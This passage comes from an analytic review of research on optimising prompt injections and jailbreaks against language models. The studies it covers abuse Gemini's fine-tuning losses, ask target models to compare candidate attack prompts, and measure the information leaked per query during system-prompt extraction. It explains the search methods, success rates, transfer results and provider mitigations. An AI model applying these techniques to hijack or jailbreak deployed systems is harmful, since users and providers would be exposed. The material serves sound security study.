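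A second test came closer to a real search. The researchers took three trivia questions with short answers, such as Scooby-Doo's breed. They made ten versions of each question by adding a random token to the end, using only versions that Gemini still answered correctly. They then picked the version with the lowest training loss and checked where it ranked by log-probability. They repeated this 100 times for each question with new random tokens.

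Choosing by training loss usually gave one of the top few of the ten versions, though not always the best. A search can make progress with this signal because each step only has to choose better than chance. The short answers made the test fairly demanding, but Gemini already answered every version correctly, and an attacker most needs the loss to work when the target string is still very unlikely.

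### The experiment

Labunets and colleagues tested the attack on 40 examples from PurpleLlama, a collection of security tests published by Meta. In each one, a user asks about a document or some code in which someone has hidden an instruction. The instruction might tell the model to give a false summary, misstate the output of a program, or send the user to a phishing site. The researchers left out examples whose instructions were in an unusual encoding, because Gemini did not follow them.

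The attack kept each handwritten instruction and added 20 tokens of filler before it and 20 after it. In each round, the search used the training loss to choose which filler token to replace. It then tested 1,000 replacements and kept the one with the lowest loss, or made no change if none lowered the loss. The search ran for 45 rounds and went back to the original filler twice.

PurpleLlama's judge was too lenient for this purpose. If the hidden instruction was to report the output of some code as 10, the judge's only question was whether the reply contained "10". Gemini often mentioned the number while warning the user that a comment in the code was meant to override the real answer. Labunets and colleagues rewrote the judge's questions to count such replies as failures. The new questions also accepted correct answers that the old ones had missed, such as a number written out in words.

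After each round, the researchers ran the current trigger on Gemini 20 times, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The reported success rate for each example is the highest from any round, measured on the same example the search had optimised.

### What the loss added

A rise in success after 45 rounds would not by itself show that the training loss had helped, because some random changes might also have made the instruction more effective. The researchers therefore ran the whole attack again with random numbers in place of the losses:

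| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, not optimised | 27.5% | 42.5% |
| Search with random numbers | 43.8% | 61.3% |
| Search with real losses | 65.3% | 82.0% |

When random numbers replaced the reported losses, the search chose token replacements blindly, but the researchers still tested the trigger after every round and kept the best result according to the judge. This made it a black-box search with a 0-1 criterion. The version with real losses used the same criterion at the end, and the same filler, number of rounds and kind of replacement. The proxy loss therefore accounts for the gap between the two versions, which was 21.5 percentage points on 1.5 Flash and 20.7 on 1.0 Pro.

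That is a little over half of the total improvement on each model. The rest came from changes that needed no loss. For 15 of the 40 examples, the researchers had found the original instruction ambiguous and started the search with an extra phrase telling the model to follow a new instruction. The phrase may account for some of the improvement in both versions of the search, because the unoptimised instructions lacked it. Choosing the best of 45 rounds also raises the scores of both versions, because some rounds score well by chance.

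The search on 1.0 Pro also suggests that the loss was useful. With real losses, the success rate rose quickly for the first ten rounds or so and then more slowly, while with random numbers it hardly changed between rounds. On 1.5 Flash, much of the improvement came soon after the search started and soon after each return to the original filler.

The standard deviations were about four percentage points, much less than the gap between the two versions. They measure variation from rescoring the same triggers, not from repeating the search. The gap is between eight and nine of the 40 examples on each model.

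The loss-guided attack did poorly when the hidden instruction was to send users to a phishing site to reset their password. It succeeded on around 10% of these examples with 1.5 Flash and 20% with 1.0 Pro. Labunets and colleagues think Google had trained the models to resist phishing. Instructions to misreport the output of code worked 80% of the time on 1.0 Pro but 40% on 1.5 Flash, perhaps because the newer model was better at analysing code. The success rate was above 60% for every other kind of instruction on both models.

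### Time, cost and the comparison with black-box search

The attack took 90 fine-tuning jobs per example, two for each round. Each job scored about 1,000 candidates, so the search used roughly 90,000 loss values to optimise one trigger. Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time, and the researchers paid less than $10 in total, all for the replies they needed to measure success.

The main drawback was speed. Attacking one example took about 15 hours on 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash, compared with 15 minutes for the version with random numbers. Both versions ran for the same number of rounds, but in 60 hours an attacker could have run the random version 240 times.

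A better black-box search would use the judge's verdicts not only to pick the best trigger at the end but also to decide which one to change next, as Shi and colleagues did in their random-variation attack. The 43.8% is therefore a fair baseline for measuring how much the loss contributed, but a poor estimate of what a black-box attacker could achieve against 1.5 Flash.

Labunets and colleagues contrast their results with those Google reported earlier for Gemini 1.5. Google used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best triggers, with 15 million queries and internal access to the model. Its triggers made the model disclose sensitive information at most 9% of the time. But Google was looking for universal triggers, while Labunets and colleagues optimised a separate trigger for each example, which is much easier. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is weak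 evidence of how useful training losses are relative to Google's internal access.

In a simulation on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the researchers could calculate the real cross-entropy. Testing more candidates in each round raised the success rate at first, but not significantly beyond 1,000 candidates. With 2,000, the loss fell further without a matching rise in success. Even an exact cross-entropy loss can therefore keep falling after the success rate levels off, so removing $K$ from the reported loss would not have made it a perfect predictor of success.

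### Transfer to other Gemini models

An attacker may be able to fine-tune one model but want to attack another. Labunets and colleagues tested this by taking the finished triggers and running them, without changes, on other versions of Gemini:

| Triggers optimised on | Tested on | Original instruction | Random numbers | Real losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
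| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 39.5% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newest model tested, the advantage of real losses nearly disappeared. Triggers from 1.0 Pro succeeded 86.5% of the time when the search used real losses and 82.5% when it used random numbers. The 82.5% figure had a standard deviation of 6 points, so the 4-point difference could easily be noise.

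Almost any of these triggers worked on 2.0 Flash, including those from a blind search on an older model, so the high success rate there is not evidence that the training loss produces powerful triggers. Labunets and colleagues suggest that 2.0 Flash was better at following instructions in general, including hidden ones. Someone who saw only the original and optimised success rates, 45.5% and 86.5%, would probably credit the loss with the whole improvement.

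The loss did help somewhat on other models. Triggers optimised on 1.0 Pro kept an advantage of about 11 points on both 1.5 Flash and 1.5 Pro, roughly half their advantage on 1.0 Pro itself. Triggers optimised on 1.5 Flash kept 5 points on 1.5 Pro and almost nothing on 1.0 Pro. Some of the benefit of using the loss seems to have been specific to the model that supplied it, while the benefit of adding random tokens transferred more easily.

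### Google's mitigation

The researchers reported the attack to Google in November 2024, and Google changed the service in early April 2025. It raised the minimum size of a training step and required the service to process several examples in each batch.

Because of the limit on step size, training now changes the model as the job proceeds. A loss reported partway through comes from a model that has already learned from earlier examples, including other candidate triggers paired with the same target string. The loss therefore no longer measures how likely the original model was to produce that string.

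The service reports only the average loss for each batch, which hides the individual losses. Suppose a batch contains four triggers with losses of 20, 20, 20 and 12. The attacker sees only the average, 18, which would be the same if all four had a loss of 18. Even if the attacker could tell that one trigger was unusually good, the average would not show which one. Differences in $K$ between the four inputs also affect the average and can hide a real improvement.

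Labunets and colleagues report no success rates from after the change, so their results do not show how much protection it gives. They argue that such limits can't be a general solution because honest customers need the same controls. A suitable step size depends on the amount of training data, and small steps often make training more stable. Google's business platform guide *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* advises customers that they can lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, to avoid overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones). Larger batches also prevent developers from spotting a single faulty example by its unusually high loss.

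The effect on honest customers depends on where the provider sets the limits. Nobody needs training steps that leave the model unchanged, so a provider could rule those out with almost no effect on honest customers. If the provider sets a higher minimum to get a wide safety margin, it could also exclude step sizes that some customers would use. Customers who keep the default settings, as Google recommends for a first attempt, would not notice either limit.

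A provider could instead scan the training data for attacks, but these would be hard to spot. A training example with a wrong summary of a document looks much like ordinary data with a mistake, and an attacker can disguise more obvious content. Labunets and colleagues say that a provider could not have distinguished their fine-tuning jobs from normal ones.

The researchers ran the full experiment only on Gemini. Around January 2025, while they were testing the attack on GPT-4 models, OpenAI began enforcing a minimum step size of its own. They had not yet reported anything to OpenAI and do not know why it made the change.

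### The service since 2025

The service that Labunets and colleagues attacked no longer offers fine-tuning. Google deprecated the last model that supported it, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, in May 2025, according to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025). In November 2025, Google still planned to bring the feature back, but by mid-October 2026 it had not announced a return in its API changelog (Google, 2026). By then it had also shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model on which random triggers did almost as well as optimised ones.

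Customers can still fine-tune Gemini on the business platform, now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available there on 20 November 2026. The platform's documentation describes a training loss for each step, but lists it for Gemini 2.0 Flash and not for the newer model. Labunets and colleagues did not run their attack on this platform, and a reported loss does not by itself show that an attacker could score individual triggers.

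Newer models also reason before they answer, which makes a training loss harder to use. Google recommends turning reasoning off or minimizing it in fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning teaches them to give the desired answer directly. A loss calculated this way measures how likely the model is to give the target string without reasoning first, so it has the same limitation as log-probabilities that an API returns only with reasoning turned off.

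## Asking the target model which of two prompts is closer to the goal

A provider can hide log-probabilities and restrict its fine-tuning service, but it still has to return text. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that text alone can guide a search, even when every candidate so far has failed. Their attacker shows the target model two versions of an input and asks which is more likely to produce the behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker needs only the answer, not probabilities or a second model. Zhang and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, prompt injections, and images altered so that a model misidentifies what they show.

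### Ratings and comparisons

The attacker asks the model to compare two candidates because rating each one from 1 to 100, though simpler, gives results that are too coarse. When researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that handles images, how confident it was that a picture contained a dog, nearly every answer was 0, 5 or 95. An attacker who changes the picture slightly and gets 95 again can't tell whether the change helped. Models also often refuse to rate a jailbreak prompt, but will usually compare two of them.

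Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, found a similar pattern with ordinary exam questions. They asked each of five models which of two questions it was more confident it had answered correctly, then combined many such choices into a confidence score for each question. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' direct ratings of their confidence did, but the average gain was only 3.5 percentage points on the paper's main measure.

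The comparisons also worked better when the model could see its own answers. GPT-4o scored 87.2% with its answers and 81.9% without them, below the 84.0% from direct ratings. An attacker's comparison resembles the case without answers, because the target model judges two prompts before replying to either. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) adds that studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is more reliable, and that the result can depend on how researchers measure it. A check against the target model's own logits is therefore better evidence than results from exam questions.

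### The check against true logits

Zhang and colleagues ran this check on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. An attack altered a picture step by step to lower the logit of the correct label. At each step, they asked the model whether the new picture was less likely than the current one to contain the labeled object, and compared its answer with the actual change in the logit.

The model often rejected pictures that were improvements. It also accepted some that were worse, but only when the two logits were close. A false rejection wastes one query and leaves the attacker with the current candidate, whereas a false acceptance makes the search continue from a worse candidate, which the next picture is then compared against.

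Let $a$ be the share of candidates that are real improvements, $t$ the share of those that the model accepts, and $f$ the share of the other candidates that it accepts. If a correct acceptance lowers the true loss by $g$ on average and a false one raises it by $h$, the average progress per comparison is

$$a\,t\,g - (1-a)\,f\,h$$

Suppose 5% of candidates are improvements, each with a gain of $g$, and the model accepts 40% of them. With no false acceptances, average progress is $0.020g$ per comparison. Perfect answers would give $0.050g$, so the search takes 2.5 times as long as it would with perfect answers, but it still reaches the goal. If the model also accepts 3% of the worse candidates, and each does as much harm as an improvement does good, progress becomes $-0.0085g$ and the search moves away from the goal. If those false acceptances happen only in near-ties and do a tenth of the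 harm, progress is $0.017g$, close to the rate with no false acceptances.

The finding that false acceptances were limited to near-ties is therefore important, but it comes from testing one model on images. Replacing words can change a model's behaviour much more abruptly than altering a patch of an image, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the check on text. They also found that closed models accepted new candidates more readily. This speeds up the search if the extra acceptances are correct, but moves it away from the goal if they are not. An attacker who can't see the logits has no direct way to check whether they are correct.

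### An order without a size

In the text attacks, the trigger ends in a suffix of random tokens. At each step, the attacker replaces a random stretch of the suffix, asks the target model whether the old or new version is closer to the goal, and continues from the version the model picks. This is hill climbing, a search that accepts a change only when it appears to be an improvement.

Each answer tells the attacker which version is better but not by how much. The missing size matters less for this kind of search, which only needs to know whether a change helped. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used log-probabilities in a search of the same design, which Zhang and colleagues took as their baseline for jailbreaks. It changes a few neighbouring tokens at random and keeps the change if the log-probability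 of an agreeable first word goes up, regardless of how much. If comparisons ranked candidates by the same log-probability without error, the two searches would accept exactly the same changes.

The size of an improvement matters when an attacker has to combine results from several conversations. Suppose a change to the trigger raises the log-probability of success by 3 in one conversation and lowers it by 0.1 in each of two others. The average rises by 0.93, so an attacker minimising cross-entropy would keep the change. An attacker with only comparisons would learn only that the change helped in one conversation and hurt in two. This makes comparisons less suitable for universal triggers. Zhang and colleagues optimised a separate trigger for each case and mention universal ones only as a possible extension.

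Repeated comparisons can recover some information about size. One of the methods that Shrivastava and colleagues used to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, originally a way to rank competitors from the results of their matches:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

If candidate $i$ wins three-quarters of its comparisons with candidate $j$, its score $s_i$ is three times $s_j$. The method depends on the answers being somewhat inconsistent. If the model always picked the better candidate, repeating the question would not show how large the gap was. The scores are also only relative, so the attacker still has to run a trigger and look at the reply to learn whether it works at all.

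### Prompt injections with and without log-probabilities

For prompt injections, Zhang and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to make 56 cases, covering 14 types of hidden instruction and four user tasks: summarising, translating, reviewing code and reviewing a CV. An attack succeeded if the model carried out the malicious function call.

| Target model | Before optimisation | Search with log-probabilities | Search with comparisons |
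|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.1% | 85.7% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1% | 61.4% | 75.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6% | not available | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8% | not available | 62.5% |

With 56 cases, each case is worth 1.8 percentage points, so the two searches differ by one case on GPT-4o and by one case in the other direction on GPT-4o mini. A very large difference between the two signals is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one could easily go unnoticed, because a measured rate of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 84%.

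On Llama, comparisons were ahead by about seven cases. By an ordinary test for two separate samples, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in eight even if the two searches were equally good. The Llama figures are also slightly inconsistent, because 42.1% and 61.4% correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 57 but not 56, while 75.0% fits 56 but not 57.

The Claude results are the most relevant to providers that, like Anthropic, hide log-probabilities. The success rate roughly doubled on both models, but the experiment had no control in which random answers replaced the model's comparisons. When Labunets and colleagues ran such a control in their attack on Gemini's fine-tuning service, random choices produced almost half of the improvement. Some of the gain on Claude may likewise come from trying many suffixes.

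The table is also a poor guide to which model is most robust. Zhang and colleagues added defensive system prompts to GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, because the attacks would otherwise have succeeded too easily before optimisation. They also varied the wording of the hidden instructions between models, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

### The gap on GPT-4.1 mini

The jailbreak test used 50 harmful requests, with a limit of 200 queries for each. Both searches started from handwritten templates by Andriushchenko and colleagues, and both reached 100% success on GPT-4 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On GPT-4.1 mini, the comparison search succeeded on 98% of requests and the log-probability search on 56%, a gap of 21 requests, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

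Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing the model towards an agreeable opening sets off its defences and hinders the search, while asking it to compare two prompts looks harmless. This is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. A test would keep the objective the same and change only how harmful the queries look. The explanation also covers only the search, because the finished trigger still has to get a harmful request past the model's defences.

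The two searches also had different objectives. The log-probability search rewarded an agreeable first word, while the comparisons on GPT models were about which prompt the model was less likely to refuse. A prompt can avoid a refusal without producing that word. *ECHO* (2026), which introduces a jailbreak search guided by the harmfulness of the model's replies, argues that token-level signs of compliance rank similar candidates poorly. If so, the log-probability search may have done badly because of what it measured, not because its queries looked suspicious. The query limit is another possible cause. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed their search up to 10,000 steps, so a 200-query limit would have cut it short if it applied to both methods.

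The search with comparisons was also short on this model, averaging 4.9 queries, and 28% of the requests succeeded before any optimisation. If every random variation had a 28% chance of success, five unguided variations would produce at least one success 81% of the time, and ten would do so 96% of the time. The real figures would be lower because some requests are harder than others. Still, a search that ends after about five queries has had little opportunity to improve the prompt, so luck may explain much of its success.

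The results on models that initially resisted every request are better evidence that the comparisons helped. Success rose from 0% to 100% on both Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama-3.1-70B, with averages of 12.5 and 15.2 queries respectively. The templates also contributed, since the attack succeeded on 78% of requests against Claude Sonnet 3.5 and took more than twice as many queries when it started from a random suffix without the template.

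### Are more capable models more exposed?

The attack fails if the target model can't make the comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model tested, always chose the first of two images, even when the researchers swapped them. Other models can make the comparison but refuse. GPT-4o mini refused to compare jailbreak prompts, although it compared prompt injections.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that better models are more vulnerable to this attack, because they give better comparisons. The clearest support comes from the image tests, in which the attacker had 1,000 queries to stop a model recognising the object in each of 57 pictures:

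| Target model | Success with comparisons | Success with log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 26.3% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 28.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 87.7% |

Within the Qwen family, comparisons became much more useful as the models got larger. The 72B model was nevertheless the hardest of the three to attack with log-probabilities. The larger model was therefore not easier to fool in general, but its answers gave more away. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) offers some support for this, since larger models in its tests stated their confidence more consistently when the researchers reworded the question. In the Llama family, the difference between the two sizes with comparisons is one picture. (The log-probability search did unusually badly on the 90B model,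 so that baseline may be unreliable.)

The closed models don't follow the pattern. Comparisons worked on 50.8% of pictures against GPT-4o mini but 35.1% against the newer GPT-5 mini. Against Claude models, they worked on 45.6% for Haiku 3.5, 14.0% for Sonnet 3.7 and 26.3% for Opus 4. In the jailbreak test, the success rate was 100% on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 40% on Sonnet 4. A more capable model may compare prompts better, which helps the attack, but its developer may also have trained it to resist attacks better, and that can outweigh the help.

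*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports similar evidence from a much larger test, a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its general capability. This suggests that capability is a poor predictor of how exposed a model is overall. The competition doesn't test whether comparisons get more informative, because the attackers were people rather than automated searches. Shi and colleagues concluded more narrowly from their work on Gemini that models that follow instructions better are easier to attack in some cases.

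### Defences and later work

Zhang and colleagues told OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack before publishing it. They also proposed several defences but did not test them. Developers could train models to refuse questions whose answers would guide an attack. Providers could restrict models' statements of confidence on security-sensitive subjects, or look for users who send many similar queries in a row.

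Detection looks more promising against the image attack, which can take hundreds of queries, than against jailbreaks that need five or fifteen. An attacker could also spread those few queries across accounts. GPT-4o mini stopped the jailbreak search by refusing to compare prompts, but people have honest reasons to ask which of two prompts a model is more likely to refuse, such as testing its safety.

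If the target model refuses to compare prompts, the attacker can also ask a different model. AutoInject, the reinforcement learning attack described earlier, does this and builds directly on Zhang and colleagues' idea. It is the closest thing to a follow-up, though two of its three authors also worked on the original study. In one test, Chen and colleagues used a separate model's preferences to guide random changes to a suffix, which raised the success rate of prompt injections from 11.2% to 30.0% on Qwen3-4B and from 6.7% to 26.3% on Gemma3-4B. This result shows that comparisons can guide a search, but it does not replicate the original finding because it doesn't show that a target model can accurately compare prompts aimed at it.

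Chen and colleagues also noticed that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which interrupted their automated tests. They suggest training models to confirm sensitive actions with the user. Unlike the other proposals, this would protect the user no matter which signal the attacker used to find the trigger.

### Black-box or gray-box?

Zhang and colleagues call their setting black-box, and more specifically "text-only". The setting is less clearly black-box under Shi and colleagues' definitions. They count a way to approximate output probabilities as gray-box access, and a comparison approximates the order of two probabilities.

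Asking the target model to compare two prompts is better classified as a black-box attack. Anyone who can sample a model's replies can estimate a probability by counting over many samples, so if every such estimate counted as gray-box access, no attacker with enough queries would be black-box. The fine-tuning attack on Gemini differs because it relied on the training loss, a separate number that Google could stop reporting without changing what the model wrote. The model's comparison is ordinary text, so a provider can block it only by changing how the model answers or restricting who may ask.

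The comparison changes which loss an attacker can use with black-box access. Unlike the 0-1 loss, it can rank two triggers that always fail. It does not give the probability of success that the cross-entropy formula requires, so it is a proxy loss somewhere between the 0-1 loss and cross-entropy. A provider will therefore underestimate what an attacker without log-probabilities can learn if it assumes that the attacker can only count successes and failures.

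## One measurement of what each extra output is worth to an attacker

Most of the studies so far compare attacks that differ in more than what the attacker can see. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, ran the same attacks at four levels of access to the model's output. With answers alone, an attacker needed about a thousand queries. Adding logits cut that to about a hundred, and adding the model's full visible reasoning cut it to a few dozen. The paper's theorem about the fewest queries any attacker could need is wrong, but the measurements don't depend on it.

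### Information in bits

The researchers used mutual information to measure what the attacker learns from a query. This is the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If an event has probability $p$, the uncertainty about whether it happens is

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose an attack succeeds half the time, and some signal in the model's output matches the outcome 80% of the time. Before seeing the signal, the attacker has 1 bit of uncertainty. Afterwards they are 80% sure of the outcome, which leaves $h(0.8) = 0.72$ bits, so the signal provides 0.28 bits. A signal that always matched would provide 1 bit, and one that matched half the time would provide nothing.

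A signal about an attack's outcome can't provide more information than there was uncertainty to begin with. If the attack succeeds only 1% of the time, that limit is 0.08 bits.

### The experiment

The attackers tried to extract a system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model), jailbreak the model, and recover a Wikibooks article that the researchers had trained the model to forget. The seven target models were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4.

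At each level of access, the attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with logits, the answer with the model's reasoning, or all three. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, but GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 do not, so the researchers asked them to think step by step.

Two of the attacks were adaptive, meaning that they used the output of each query to choose the next. One was a version of GCG that changed a suffix one token at a time, keeping the token that most increased the probability of compliant words relative to words of refusal. Without access to logits, it estimated these probabilities by sampling. The other was PAIR, in which a second language model reads the refusal and rewrites the request. That model also received the reasoning or an average logit when they were available. The non-adaptive attack paraphrased the original request until a version worked. All attacks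 stopped after 2,000 queries.

An extracted prompt or article counted as a success if it scored at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. A jailbreak counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful, a loose criterion because a reply can be harmful without answering the request.

Mutual information between long texts and an outcome is too hard to calculate directly, so Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small language model to tell real pairs of output and outcome from mismatched ones. The better the model can do this, the more information the output must contain about the outcome. They used three standard formulas to turn the model's performance into three lower bounds on the mutual information, and took the highest.

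### How much the extra output helped

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of the effect. The abstract's figures imply that visible reasoning reduced the number of queries about thirtyfold, but the results section reports about a tenfold reduction from logits and reasoning together. The conclusion gives a range of ten to a hundred. The limit of 2,000 queries also makes the largest differences hard to measure, because an attack that needed 10,000 queries with answers alone would be stopped before it finished.

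Part of the benefit of logits may come from how the researchers adapted GCG. With logits, the attacker can read a probability from a single query. If estimating it without logits took ten samples, and each sample counted as a query, logits would cut the number of queries tenfold even if the search were identical. That is a real advantage of gray-box access, but its size depends on the number of samples, which the paper does not report. The paper also does not give separate results for GCG and PAIR. The 2,000-query limit is puzzling too, since GCG normally uses 512 queries per step and would reach the limit during its fourth step.

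Asking GPT-4o mini to think step by step lets the attacker see its reasoning, but it may also change whether the model complies. Separating these effects would require making the model reason in every condition and hiding the reasoning from some of the attackers.

Kaneko and Baldwin also plotted the number of queries against the estimated information per query, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means that twice as much information halves the number of queries:

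| Target model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Slope, non-adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

The slopes for adaptive attacks are very close to −1. The paraphrasing attack ignores the extra output, so making that output more informative should do little to reduce the number of queries the attack needs. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, treats this contrast between the attacks as a sanity check.

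According to the paper, none of the adaptive slopes differs significantly from −1. The p-value for DeepSeek-R1 is 0.039, below the usual threshold, but one such value is likely to appear by chance among about twenty regressions. The high p-values are harder to explain. The paper reports each model's smallest p-value across the three tasks, and for all three OLMo models it is above 0.85. If the true slope were −1 and the regressions were independent, a smallest p-value that high would occur about once in 300 times for any one model. Either the standard errors are too large or the paper describes the p-values incorrectly, so the p-values add little information beyond the slopes.

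It is also somewhat unclear what the information estimates measure. The moderation classifier judges a jailbreak from the text of the reply, so once an attacker has seen the reply, logits can't add any information about whether that query succeeded. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin report that logits or reasoning added about half a bit per query. Perhaps their small model couldn't predict the classifier's verdict from the text alone and could use the logits more easily. The estimates would then partly reflect how easy the output was to interpret.

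The researchers also changed the settings that control how random the model's replies are. Less random replies provided less information by their estimates, and attacks took more queries. Under the inverse relationship they report, halving the information doubles the number of queries, although they call this increase exponential.

### The claimed minimum number of queries

The theorem concerns an attacker who wants to determine some property $T$ of the model with a probability of error of at most $\varepsilon$. If a query reveals at most $I$ bits about $T$, the theorem states that the attacker needs at least this many queries:

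$$N \geq \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}$$

A simple case contradicts the formula. Let $T$ be a yes-or-no property whose two answers are equally likely, and suppose one reply reveals the answer exactly. Then $I$ is 1 bit, and the attacker knows the answer after one query. But the formula requires $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ queries for an error of $\varepsilon = 0.001$, and about 20 for an error of one in a million.

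The theorem also allows one answer to be much more likely than the other, which makes its error worse. If the answer is "no" 99% of the time, an attacker can guess "no" without any queries and be wrong 1% of the time. Yet if a 5% error rate is acceptable, the formula still gives a minimum of 54 queries, even if each one reveals the answer exactly.

The proof starts correctly, from Fano's inequality. This is a standard way to show that a task is impossible with too little information, and Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, survey its uses. The idea is that someone who can nearly always guess $T$ correctly can't have much uncertainty left about it. If $T$ has $K$ possible values and an initial uncertainty of $H(T)$ bits, $N$ queries must satisfy

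$$N I \;\geq\; H(T) - \big[\,h(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \log_2(K-1)\,\big]$$

The term in brackets is the uncertainty that may remain. Kaneko and Baldwin observe that it is less than $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which implies that $NI \geq H(T) - \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. They instead conclude that $NI \geq \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, dropping $H(T)$ and treating the amount to be subtracted as the minimum. In the yes-or-no example, the correct bound is $1 - 9.97$, which is negative and so places no limit on the attacker.

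Without that step, Fano's inequality gives a sensible answer. The attacker in the example needs $1 - h(0.001) = 0.989$ bits, which a single one-bit reply provides. As the tolerated error approaches zero, the requirement rises towards $H(T)$ but can't exceed it, because $H(T)$ is all the information there is to learn about $T$. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) derives this form of the bound for equally likely values and shows that it can't be improved in general. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which applies Fano's inequality to jailbreak evaluation, also keeps the initial uncertainty in its formula.

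The proof has another gap for adaptive attackers, because it assumes that $N$ queries can't reveal more than $N$ times as much as the best single query. Suppose a model protects a 1,000-bit secret with one of 1,024 equally likely passwords, but will reveal the password if asked. Asking for the password yields 10 bits, while guessing it yields about 1 bit on average because the guess nearly always fails. By the proof's reasoning, two queries could reveal at most 20 bits, but an attacker who asks for the password and then uses it gets all 1,010 bits. Repairing this step requires defining $I$ as the most that a query could reveal given anything the attacker might already have learned.

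### When the logarithm is right

The number of queries does grow with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when each reply is an independent, noisy hint about the same yes-or-no fact, because each additional hint cuts the attacker's chance of error by roughly the same factor. *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) gives the general rule, which divides the logarithm by the Hellinger divergence, a measure of how much the replies differ between the two cases. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends such results to answers that are not equally likely.

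But even here the theorem's formula does not give a true minimum. For the signal that matches the truth 80% of the time and provides 0.28 bits, the formula requires at least 36 queries to reach an error rate of 0.1%. An attacker who makes 21 queries and goes with the majority is wrong slightly less often than that. One who stops as soon as one answer leads by five gets the same accuracy with only about eight queries on average. Kaneko and Baldwin use this sequential test to argue that their bound is tight.

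For long hidden texts, the paper derives a valid bound before simplifying it. If the text is one of $K$ equally likely possibilities, and the replies are independent once the text is fixed, then

$$N \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I}$$

If a system prompt has 1,000 bits of uncertainty and each reply reveals 10 bits, an attacker needs at least 100 queries at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. Kaneko and Baldwin replace the numerator with $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, which lowers the minimum to one query. This lower bound is true but useless because it omits the amount of text to extract, which mainly determines how many queries the attacker needs.

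The slopes near −1 aren't evidence for the theorem, because the valid bounds also have $I$ in the denominator and predict the same slope. Testing the theorem would require varying $\varepsilon$ and checking whether the number of queries rises with its logarithm, which none of the regressions do. The paper also reports that no adaptive attack needed fewer queries than the formula requires, but a formula that is false in general can still hold for particular attacks, especially inefficient ones. The information estimates are also lower bounds, and dividing by an underestimate makes the supposed minimum too high.

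Kaneko and Baldwin revised the paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and added an assumption to the parts about long texts and continuous quantities. The main theorem and its proof stayed the same, and the abstract on the paper's NeurIPS page still states the bound. In November 2025, MBZUAI described the bound as proved. *SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses it unchanged to analyse attacks on newer models, including GPT-5.4.

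### Learning a secret and finding a trigger

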